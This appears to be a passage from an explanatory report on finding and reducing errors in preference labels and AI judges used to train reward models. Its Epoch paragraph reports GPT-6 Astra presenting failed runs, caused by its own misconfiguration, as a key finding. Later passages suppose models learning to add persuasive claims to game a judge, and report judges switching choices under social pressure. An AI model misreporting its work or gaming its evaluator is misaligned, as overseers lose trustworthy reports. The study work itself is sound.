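In an expert comparison, specialists label a small random sample without a time limit, and the developer compares their labels with the raters'. This is the most direct way to find errors that raters share. It works only if the specialists do not make the same errors, so they should not see the raters' labels or an AI system's suggestions before labeling.

The direction of raters' errors matters as much as their number. Suppose experts mark the better answer in each of 200 pairs, the longer answer is better in half of them, and the raters get 50 pairs wrong. If the errors have nothing to do with length, raters should wrongly choose the longer answer in about 25 of those pairs. If they do so in 36 or more, length is almost certainly influencing them, because chance would produce a split that uneven only about 0.1% of the time. The sample needs to be balanced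 because if the longer answer were better in nearly every pair, raters would be choosing the shorter one in nearly every error.

This test pools labels from many raters, so it takes far fewer expert judgments than assessing each rater separately. The developer can repeat it to check whether confidence, formatting or agreement with the user biases the labels, but can find only the biases they think to test for.

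Sometimes the developer can create the necessary pairs. *JudgmentBench* did this to estimate the influence of length. Longer legal work was usually better, so the study regenerated the weaker piece in 300 comparisons to reverse which one was longer, then had lawyers judge the pairs again. It did not treat all of length's influence as bias, because extra length may bring extra substance.

### Estimating error rates without gold labels

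In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each rater's error rates from the labels alone. It assumes that every item has one true label and that, given the true label, raters make their mistakes independently. The method starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out:

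1. Use the current guesses to estimate how often each rater gives each label when the truth is A and when it is B.
2. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each true label. The probability that the truth is A is proportional to the overall share of A items multiplied by each rater's probability of giving the label they gave if the truth is A.

The steps repeat until the estimates settle. Suppose they settle on an accuracy of 90% for one rater and 60% for each of two others. If the first says A and the others say B, the majority vote is B. But if A and B are equally common, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, so the method chooses A.

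It may seem impossible to learn who is accurate without any correct answers, but the pattern of agreement contains that information. For two equally common labels and raters who are equally accurate on both, define x for each pair of raters as twice their agreement rate minus one. The first rater's accuracy, a, then follows from

`(2a - 1)² = x₁₂ × x₁₃ / x₂₃`

In the example, the first rater agrees with each of the other two 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. The x values are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so 2a − 1 = 0.8 for the first rater, which gives an accuracy of 90%.

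Now suppose that the second and third raters always choose the longer answer, which is still correct 60% of the time. They agree with the first rater 58% of the time, as before, but they always agree with each other. The same calculation therefore estimates that the two biased raters are 100% accurate and the careful rater is 58% accurate. An extension called GLAD also estimates how easy each item is, but without gold labels, it can't distinguish an item that nearly everyone gets wrong from an easy item with the opposite answer.

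When errors are independent, Dawid-Skene can help considerably. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters, two of them adversarial, who missed one kind of item more often than the other. With three labels per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1% of the true labels and majority voting recovered 79.4%. Much of this advantage came from dealing with the worst raters, since it was only 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points in a version without adversarial raters.

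Adding raters may not fix errors that the raters share. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that methods that treat judges' votes as independent can keep getting a fixed share of answers wrong however many judges are added, even if each judge is better than chance. Sometimes the judges collectively settle on the wrong answer, and these methods treat their agreement as overwhelming evidence. A method that models how the votes depend on each other can do better. The paper is about AI judges, but the proof concerns votes, so it applies equally to people.

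Estimating annotators' reliability from preference labels has two other problems. The estimates are unreliable for people who have labelled few items. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) found that a related method gave its lowest reliability scores mainly to such people. There is also no single true label when people reasonably disagree. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied Dawid-Skene to safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and the model treated legitimate minority opinions as incompetence.

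### Finding labels copied from AI

Raters who copy the same chatbot make the same mistakes, so they can look reliable under Dawid-Skene. Zhang and colleagues propose a score that gives no credit for agreement a chatbot could have produced. The developer has a chatbot label the items and groups them by that label. Within each group, a rater's score is how often their label matches another rater's label on the same item, minus how often it matches the other rater's label on a different item.

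Raters who copy a chatbot can be detected by scoring how often a rater's labels match a careful rater's on the same item, minus how often they match on different items. Suppose that, among items where the chatbot chose A, careful raters choose A 70% of the time and two careful raters agree on the same item 80% of the time. Their labels on different items match by coincidence 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so each scores 22 points. A rater who copied the chatbot chose A every time, which matches a careful rater's label 70% of the time whether the items are the same or different, so the copier scores zero.

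Zhang and colleagues tested the score on real datasets, including MultiPref, in which they replaced some raters with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, some answered at random and some nearly always gave the most common label. On MultiPref, the new score ranked a randomly chosen original rater above a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time, compared with 68% for Dawid-Skene. Dawid-Skene did well when few raters copied GPT-4 but got worse as more did. In the worst tenth of the mixtures of raters, it ranked the original rater higher 41% of the time or less, so it tended to favor cheaters.

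The method works best when the developer correctly guesses which chatbot the cheaters used, since labels from a different model remove less of the copied agreement. It can't distinguish a copier from a careful rater who agrees with the chatbot on everything. It also counts agreement that comes from other shared habits as evidence of effort, for example when raters favour longer answers and the chatbot doesn't.

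### Checks on the reward model

Bad labels can also affect the reward model in measurable ways. Wu found that the model's accuracy on held-back labels is a weak guide to label quality. The average margin between the scores of preferred and rejected answers falls sooner as labels get worse, but it is meaningful only when compared with the margin of a similar model trained on better labels. Harder pairs also shrink the margin, and a shared bias may widen it, because raters who all favor longer answers produce labels that are easy to predict.

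The developer can also calculate the correlation between an answer's score and its length. This correlation rose in Wu's smaller model when only a tenth of the labels were wrong. Good answers are often longer, so a positive correlation does not prove there is a problem. A more direct test is to score padded and trimmed versions of the same answer, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did.

Wu also applied two statistical tests that detect corruption more reliably. McNemar's test compares two reward models on the same test pairs, counting only the pairs that one model ranks correctly and the other does not. At 10% corruption, the clean and corrupted models differed on about 970 of the 8,552 test pairs, and the corrupted model ranked about 77 fewer correctly. The test statistic is 77²/970, or 6.1, which would occur by chance only about 1% of the time if the models were equally good. Results varied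 between training runs, and the test detected 10% corruption in 64% of comparisons and corruption of 20% or more in all of them.

The second test used five models trained from different random starting points at each level of corruption. It detected every level, including 10%. Wu notes that developers normally lack the known-clean reference and the several trained models such tests require. Even Wu's "clean" labels were imperfect, since the dataset's creators agreed with its raters only about 63% of the time. Wu tested only swapped labels. If persuasive answers had misled the raters, and the same raters had supplied the test labels, the biased model might have scored higher than an unbiased one.

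Some automatic evaluators read both answers together, so they also need to be checked for sensitivity to answer order. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes one that scored 94.9% on a test in which the preferred answer always came first. Swapping the answers reduced this to 19.2%, so it would have scored about 57% with the answers in random order. An ordinary reward model avoids this error because it scores each answer separately.

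Reading the data can reveal errors that don't show up in the statistics. Wu recounts that UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, had a scoring bug, and that fixing it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting examples by hand, months after the dataset's release.

### Which checks reveal which conditions

A developer who suspects a particular condition can use the table to choose a check. The entries describe only typical cases, because the same condition can lead different raters to different mistakes.

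| Condition | Checks likely to reveal it | Checks likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses of attention | Gold questions and repeats spread through the session; response times | A gold test at the start; overall agreement |
| Standards that shift over weeks | The same items repeated in different weeks; agreement by batch, if raters drift apart | Repeats within one session; agreement, if raters drift together |
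| Short time limits | Untimed expert labels; the same items with a longer limit | Easy gold questions; comparing raters' speeds when all are rushed |
| Confident, long or flattering answers | Expert labels sorted by the direction of error; difficult gold questions; paired versions of an answer | Easy gold questions; repeats; agreement; Dawid-Skene; held-back accuracy |
| Missing expertise | Specialists' labels; difficult gold questions | Response times; agreement, if raters share a misconception |
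| AI suggestions on the screen | Labels from people who did not see the suggestions | Agreement; response times; easy gold questions |
| Screen layout and question wording | Random assignment to different layouts or wordings; swapped answers, for position effects | Agreement and repeats under a single layout |
| No settled preference | Repeats after a delay; reworded questions | Easy gold questions; response times |
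| Clicking at random | Gold questions; repeats; response times, if the rater hurries | Runs of identical labels |
| Always clicking the same side | Runs of identical labels; swapped repeats; gold questions | Ordinary repeats |
| Copying a chatbot | Zhang and colleagues' score; very fast work on long answers | Easy gold questions; agreement; Dawid-Skene, if many raters copy |

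## How to collect and use feedback so that errors are fewer

A check finds bad labels only after the developer has paid for them. Preventing errors is often cheaper, but many ways to prevent them slow collection down. The delay matters because preference labels are most useful when they compare answers from the model in training, as Lambert explains, and they become less useful as that model changes. A developer who doubles the time per label may therefore have to hire more raters instead of waiting longer.

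### Choosing, briefing and paying raters

Specialists can supply missing expertise, but they are expensive, so it makes sense to save them for pairs that other raters can't judge. The developer also has to decide whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the answers. Lambert credits the AI researcher John Schulman with raising this question. A separate rater has less reason to reward agreement with the writer's beliefs, but using one makes long conversations hard to collect, because the rater has to choose an answer before the writer can reply to it.

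Training raters takes time at the start of a project. According to Lambert, the first weeks of a typical six-week contract are spent on calibration, and the buyer hopes the labels will visibly improve the model by week four or five.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) measured how much guidance and tools improve raters' labels. The same people labelled three similar sets of answer pairs under different conditions, and each set of labels was used to train a reward model. When raters saw only the conversation and the two answers, the model's test score rose by 0.4 points. When they also had guidelines and notes on each task, such as how objective the question was, the gain was 1.1 points. When they could also use search engines and leading chatbots, the gain was 3.2 points. Some of that last increase may reflect the chatbots' opinions rather than more careful human checking.

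Session limits and hourly pay address tiredness and haste, but the evidence for them comes from work other than rating AI outputs. Breaks partly reset mammogram readers' thresholds without clearly improving their accuracy. Paying by the minute made people better at spotting planets in graphs but cost about 40% more per graph.

### Making a judgment easier to check

Raters comparing two long answers have to keep many claims in mind at once. In *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a language model split each answer into single claims. The interface faded the less relevant claims and drew lines between similar claims in the two answers. Raters could still read the original text.

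Each of 160 crowdworkers judged five pairs with this screen and five with an ordinary one. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 66.3%, and each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average. The gain was 6.4 points among people who were not always fully certain of their choices. If the errors are random, one label at 66.3% accuracy is as informative as about two at 61.6%, so this screen yields more information for the same labeling time if an ordinary comparison takes more than about 17 seconds.

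"Accuracy" here means matching the labels in HH-RLHF, which are imperfect, so some of the mistakes may have been reasonable choices. Shi and colleagues also used only ten pairs, and left out those that needed specialist knowledge. They left out pairs that differed much in length too, so the experiment doesn't show whether splitting answers into claims reduces the preference for longer answers. They say the method is unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence, which depend on the whole text.

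A "can't tell" button costs less than sending every pair to a specialist. Suppose a rater knows enough to judge 60 of 100 pairs, gets 90% of those right and guesses on the other 40. Overall accuracy is 74%. If the rater passes those 40 to a specialist who is also right 90% of the time, accuracy rises to 90%, and the developer pays for 40 specialist labels instead of 100. As with a tie option, some raters will use the button to avoid work, and it helps only if raters recognize when they can't judge a pair. The programmers who judged AI-written assertions were equally confident about right and wrong ones, so they would not have used the button for many of the assertions they misjudged.

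Randomising the order of the pairs, and the side on which each answer appears, costs almost nothing and averages out most order effects.

### Scoring criteria written by experts

An expert can also help without reading every answer. For the ibuprofen question, a pharmacist could write four criteria: the answer says that ibuprofen can weaken some blood-pressure medicines, mentions the kidneys, suggests asking a pharmacist, and does not call the combination safe. A rater who knows no pharmacology can check all four. None of them gives credit for length or warmth, so they also help keep a persuasive style from swaying the rater.

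However, adding up criteria can hide a serious fault. An answer that meets 13 of 20 criteria scores 65%, whichever seven it misses. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI systems on tasks from their own research organisation, Epoch AI, using the criteria they would apply to an employee. The two leading models averaged 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if a person had submitted it. The models may have met mainly the easier criteria.

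In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their word budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A rater with a list of criteria would notice this only if the list included whether the conclusions followed from the data. Experts therefore need to mark some criteria as essential, so that an answer that fails one of them fails overall, and to check a sample of high-scoring answers for faults the list doesn't cover.

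### One careful label or several hasty ones

A developer with a fixed budget can buy a few careful labels or many quick ones. In the drift-diffusion example, a hasty rater was right 68% of the time and a careful one 82%. These are the results for one pair of answers, if the raters' errors are independent:

| Labels bought | Decision time | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| One hasty | 0.5 | 68% |
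| Three hasty | 1.6 | 76% |
| One careful | 1.9 | 82% |
| Five hasty | 2.7 | 81% |
| Seven hasty | 3.8 | 85% |

Excluding reading time, one careful label takes slightly longer than three hasty ones and is six points more accurate. Including reading time favors the careful label, because one rater has to read the answers instead of three. If reading takes each rater one unit of time, the three hasty labels take 4.6 units in total and the careful one takes 2.9.

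The comparison reverses if careful checking is slow enough. When one careful label takes as long as seven hasty ones, the majority vote of the seven is the better choice. It also reverses if haste reduces accuracy less. If three hasty raters are each right at least 73% of the time, their majority vote is at least as accurate as the careful label. For questions of taste, three people's choices also give some indication of how opinions are divided, which a single careful label can't.

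All this assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If the hasty raters skip the same check and are misled by the same confident tone, three of them may do no better than one, and using seven won't help.

Developers often spread labels over different pairs instead of collecting several for each pair and taking a vote. If errors are random, careful labels are still more efficient, because hasty ones take about 30% more total decision time to give the same certainty. Hasty labels may be better if the developer badly needs to cover more kinds of prompt.

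### Recording conditions and weighting labels

Software can store how far into a session a rater was, and how long the rater took, at almost no cost. The developer can then give less weight to labels made under poor conditions, by adding a factor k to the Bradley-Terry formula:

`P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-k(r_A - r_B)))`

Suppose repeated pairs show that raters choose an answer 80% of the time when fresh and 68% of the time late in a session. Setting k to 1 for early labels and 0.54 for late ones lets the reward model learn the same score gap, 1.39, from both. Without records of when each label was made, an equal mixture of early and late labels gives 74% and a gap of 1.05. The factor k shrinks every preference equally, so it doesn't help if tired raters start to favour longer answers. To correct for that, the developer needs to estimate a separate effect of length on late labels.

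When several people judge the same pair, the developer can also weight raters by their accuracy, as the Dawid-Skene method does. If errors are independent and A and B are equally likely to be the right answer, the best weight for a rater with accuracy p is log(p/(1 − p)), so one rater who is right 90% of the time outvotes five who are right 60% of the time.

Dropping doubtful labels is simpler but can discard useful ones. Raters disagree most on close pairs, and much of what the reward models learned in Wu's experiment came from such pairs. Sending those pairs to a careful rater keeps them in the data. Removing a rater who often gives unexpected answers makes sense if raters are meant to apply the developer's rules, but not if they are meant to represent the public's tastes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists whether to remove such raters among several design decisions that developers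 make in very different ways.

### Correcting for length and style

A developer who suspects that votes reward length and formatting can include them as extra variables in a regression:

`log-odds that A wins = (q_A - q_B) + β × (difference in length) + γ × (difference in formatting)`

Here q_A and q_B are the strengths of the two chatbots, and β and γ measure how much votes depend on length and formatting. The regression estimates all of them together from many votes. The developer then sets the differences in length and formatting to zero to estimate which chatbot would win if both wrote answers of the same length and format.

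Suppose chatbot X beats chatbot Y in 65% of votes, which is log-odds of 0.62. X's answers are typically one unit longer, and in the regression each unit of length adds 0.50 to the log-odds. Corrected for length, X's lead is 0.12, or a 53% win rate.

That figure is too low if longer answers are partly better answers. The regression's estimate of the length effect includes the effect of everything that tends to come with length, such as extra facts and useful examples. If half of the 0.50 comes from such content, X's real lead is 0.37, or 59%. Collecting more votes won't fix this, because it only makes the estimate of the same mixture more precise. The calculation also works only if each chatbot writes both short and long answers. If X's answers were always one unit longer than Y's, no regression could separate X's strength from the effect of length.

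To get better evidence about quality, the developer can have experts score the accuracy of a sample of answers and include those scores in the regression. The developer can also pad or trim an answer without changing its claims, then use the effect on votes as β.

Developers can include the same terms when training a reward model. The model learns a score plus a separate length effect, and the developer leaves out the length effect when scoring new answers. But the main score is based on the whole text and can still come to reward length, so developers still need to test the model on padded and trimmed answers.

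Lambert considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and reduce in training than sycophancy. A program can count words, but detecting unwarranted agreement requires knowing what the user believes and whether it is true. Word and heading counts would also miss another bias Lambert mentions, prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer influences the choice too much.

### Training that allows for wrong labels

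Ordinary training treats each label as a true report of the rater's preference. A noise-aware loss assumes that a share e of labels are flipped:

`P(label says A) = (1 - e) × P(A beats B) + e × P(B beats A)`

If e is 0.2 and A wins 68% of labels, the formula recovers the original 80% preference and the gap of 1.39. It also limits the effect of a single wrong label. Suppose the reward model scores A five points above B, but the label is B. The ordinary error is about 5.0, which pushes the scores hard towards B. With e at 0.1, the error is about 2.2 and the push is much weaker, because a flipped label is now the most likely explanation.

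A related method, label smoothing, trains the model towards a probability such as 90% instead of 100%. With the 90% target, an answer that wins every comparison gets a lead of about 2.2 points instead of a lead that keeps growing. Liu and colleagues list smoothing, filtering and noise-resistant losses as the usual treatments for noisy preference data.

These methods add little to the cost of training, but the developer has to estimate e. Wu objects that they assume a kind of error that software can identify, whereas wording and context produce structured errors. The formula above can make a systematic error worse. In the earlier example of the confident wrong answer, bias gave the correct answer only 40% of the labels. A developer who assumed that 20% of labels were random flips would adjust this to 33%, and the wrong answer's lead would grow from 0.41 to 0.69.

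### Replacing raters with AI judges

AI judges could avoid several of these problems. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, note that language models are fast and cheap and don't get tired. The models also give fairly repeatable answers. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), seven models labelled the same 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. When a model repeated the task under identical conditions, its median chance-corrected agreement with itself was 0.91.

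Repeatability removes random error but not systematic error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers adopted AI judges before establishing that the judges measure the right thing. The usual evidence is that AI judges' scores correlate with people's, but the judges and the people often do different tasks. On one summarisation benchmark, people compared five summaries at a time on a five-point scale. AI judges in later studies saw one or two summaries, used scales of up to 100 points, and sometimes got a different definition of fluency or none.

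#### Testing whether a judge can stand in for a person

Calderon and colleagues' test of an AI judge needs at least three human labelers and 50 to 100 items. It sets aside one person's labels and checks whether the judge or that person agrees better with the others on each item, then repeats this for each person. The judge passes if it does significantly better than at least half of them, after an allowance for being cheaper. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with at least one of four prompting methods. Each dataset had up to 24 chances to produce a pass, so this result doesn't mean a typical judge would pass.

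The original test requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens with preference labels. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the AI judge's, and measures how agreement changes. By default, disagreement may grow by at most 10%. For example, if human agreement is 0.28, disagreement is 0.72, so agreement may fall by at most 0.072.

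They tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Judges passed in 35% of the 201 combinations with a standard prompt and in 47% with each judge's best prompt. Results varied greatly by task. Every judge passed on a dataset of restaurant reviews. On a dataset about persuasiveness, replacing one human label cut agreement from 0.31 to 0.18 or less. On MultiPref, where people compare AI answers, one Gemini model raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.33 and two GPT-5.6 models lowered it to 0.24.

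One image dataset also had gold labels, so Omar and colleagues could check how passing related to accuracy. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Both tests measure agreement with people, so they inherit people's biases. Suppose raters nearly always choose the longer answer, even though it is better only 60% of the time. A judge that always chooses the longer answer will pass these tests, while one that is always right will fail. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that shared bias limits any test based on human labels, but when they simulated it, judges worse than the humans still passed less than 5% of the time.

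Passing also means little when people barely agree with each other. In most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs, human agreement was below 0.2. A judge that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1, so they recommend collecting better human labels first.

#### Sensitivity to the task design

Reiter and colleagues used the tweets from Kern and colleagues' layout experiment and gave each model 12 versions of the task. They varied whether the model judged offensive language and hate speech together or separately, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. A model's median agreement with itself fell to 0.76 when the version changed. The comparison used each model's most common label from three runs, so random variation is unlikely to explain much of the drop.

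Across all combinations of model and version, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. For offensive language, the usual margin of error, based on the number of tweets, would be ±1.5 percentage points, but allowing for the choice of model and task design widened it to ±12.8 points.

The layout of the task also affects people, but less than it affects AI judges. The spread between versions was 1.4 times as large for AI judges as for people on offensive language and 1.9 times as large on hate speech, although the two groups were not given identical versions. A developer also cannot predict a model's reaction from a trial with people. Asking about both categories together lowered the share of tweets that people labeled offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' share by 2.7 points. Showing six tweets at once made three models label more tweets as hate speech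 and four models label fewer.

Asking models to state their confidence did not solve the problem. A model's stated confidence matched how often it agreed with itself much better than how often it agreed with people, and just asking for it changed the labels. A developer has to try several reasonable versions of the task and check whether the conclusion still holds. Reiter and colleagues did not test Claude or Gemini models or train a model on the labels, so the effect on a finished chatbot is unknown.

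#### Judges under suggestion and pressure

Wu tested whether AI judges would notice a swapped choice, which most people had missed. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of answers and explained their choices. In a calmly worded follow-up message, Wu then thanked the model for choosing the answer it had not chosen and asked why that answer was better. Nine models accepted this false account at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

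This was an easier test than the human one, because the model's own choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When the first reply contained only the choice, four models accepted the false account significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still noticed the false account nearly every time.

Social pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu described the model's choice correctly but pressed it to change that choice, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. Developers don't normally pressure the models they use as judges, and many of the models tested are now old. But an answer under evaluation can include persuasive claims, such as that experts agree with it, and a model trained to get high ratings from the judge could learn to add them.

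#### Preference for their own work

An AI judge may also favour answers like its own. This is a bias only if those answers are not the best ones, so testing for it requires a separate measure of quality. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for employees on Epoch's own tasks. On such tasks, a judge that rated a model's output above a competent employee's would probably be wrong.

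The size of the bias varies between studies. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work and sometimes more. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges only slightly favoured stories from their own model family. Using a judge from another company reduces the risk, but models from different companies still share many errors, which is why the panel of nine judges was only about as informative as two independent ones.

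#### Correcting a judge with a human sample

A developer can keep most of the savings from using an AI judge by having people check a random sample. Suppose an AI judge compares two chatbots on 10,000 prompts and picks the new one 62% of the time. Careful experts also judge the answers to 500 of those prompts, chosen at random. On those 500, the experts pick the new chatbot 54% of the time and the AI judge picks it 61% of the time. The AI judge's figure is therefore seven points too high, and subtracting seven from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 55%.

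If the judge and the experts disagree on 10% of the sample, the margin of error is about ±3 points, compared with ±4.4 for the 500 expert labels alone. At 20% disagreement, most of that advantage disappears.

The correction works for an average, such as a win rate. It can't identify which of the 10,000 labels are wrong, so a reward model trained on them would still learn the judge's bias. To reduce that bias, the developer has to find where the judge and the experts differ, for example on long answers or medical questions, and send those kinds of pairs to people.
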